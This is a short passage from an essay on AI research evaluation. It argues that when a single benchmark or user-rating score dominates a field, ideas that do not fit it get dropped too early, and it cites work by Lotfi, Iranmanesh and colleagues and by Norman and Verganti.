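Relying on any single score has another drawback, which better measurement can't remove. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues argue in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that when one rule for selecting ideas dominates a field, ideas that don't fit it cannot survive. They compare this to evolution, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose can later become decisive for another. The argument applies to user-based scores as much as to exam questions. Norman and Verganti pointed out that new technologies often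 start out expensive and hard to use, so a field that funded only what today's users rate highly would drop many of them too early.
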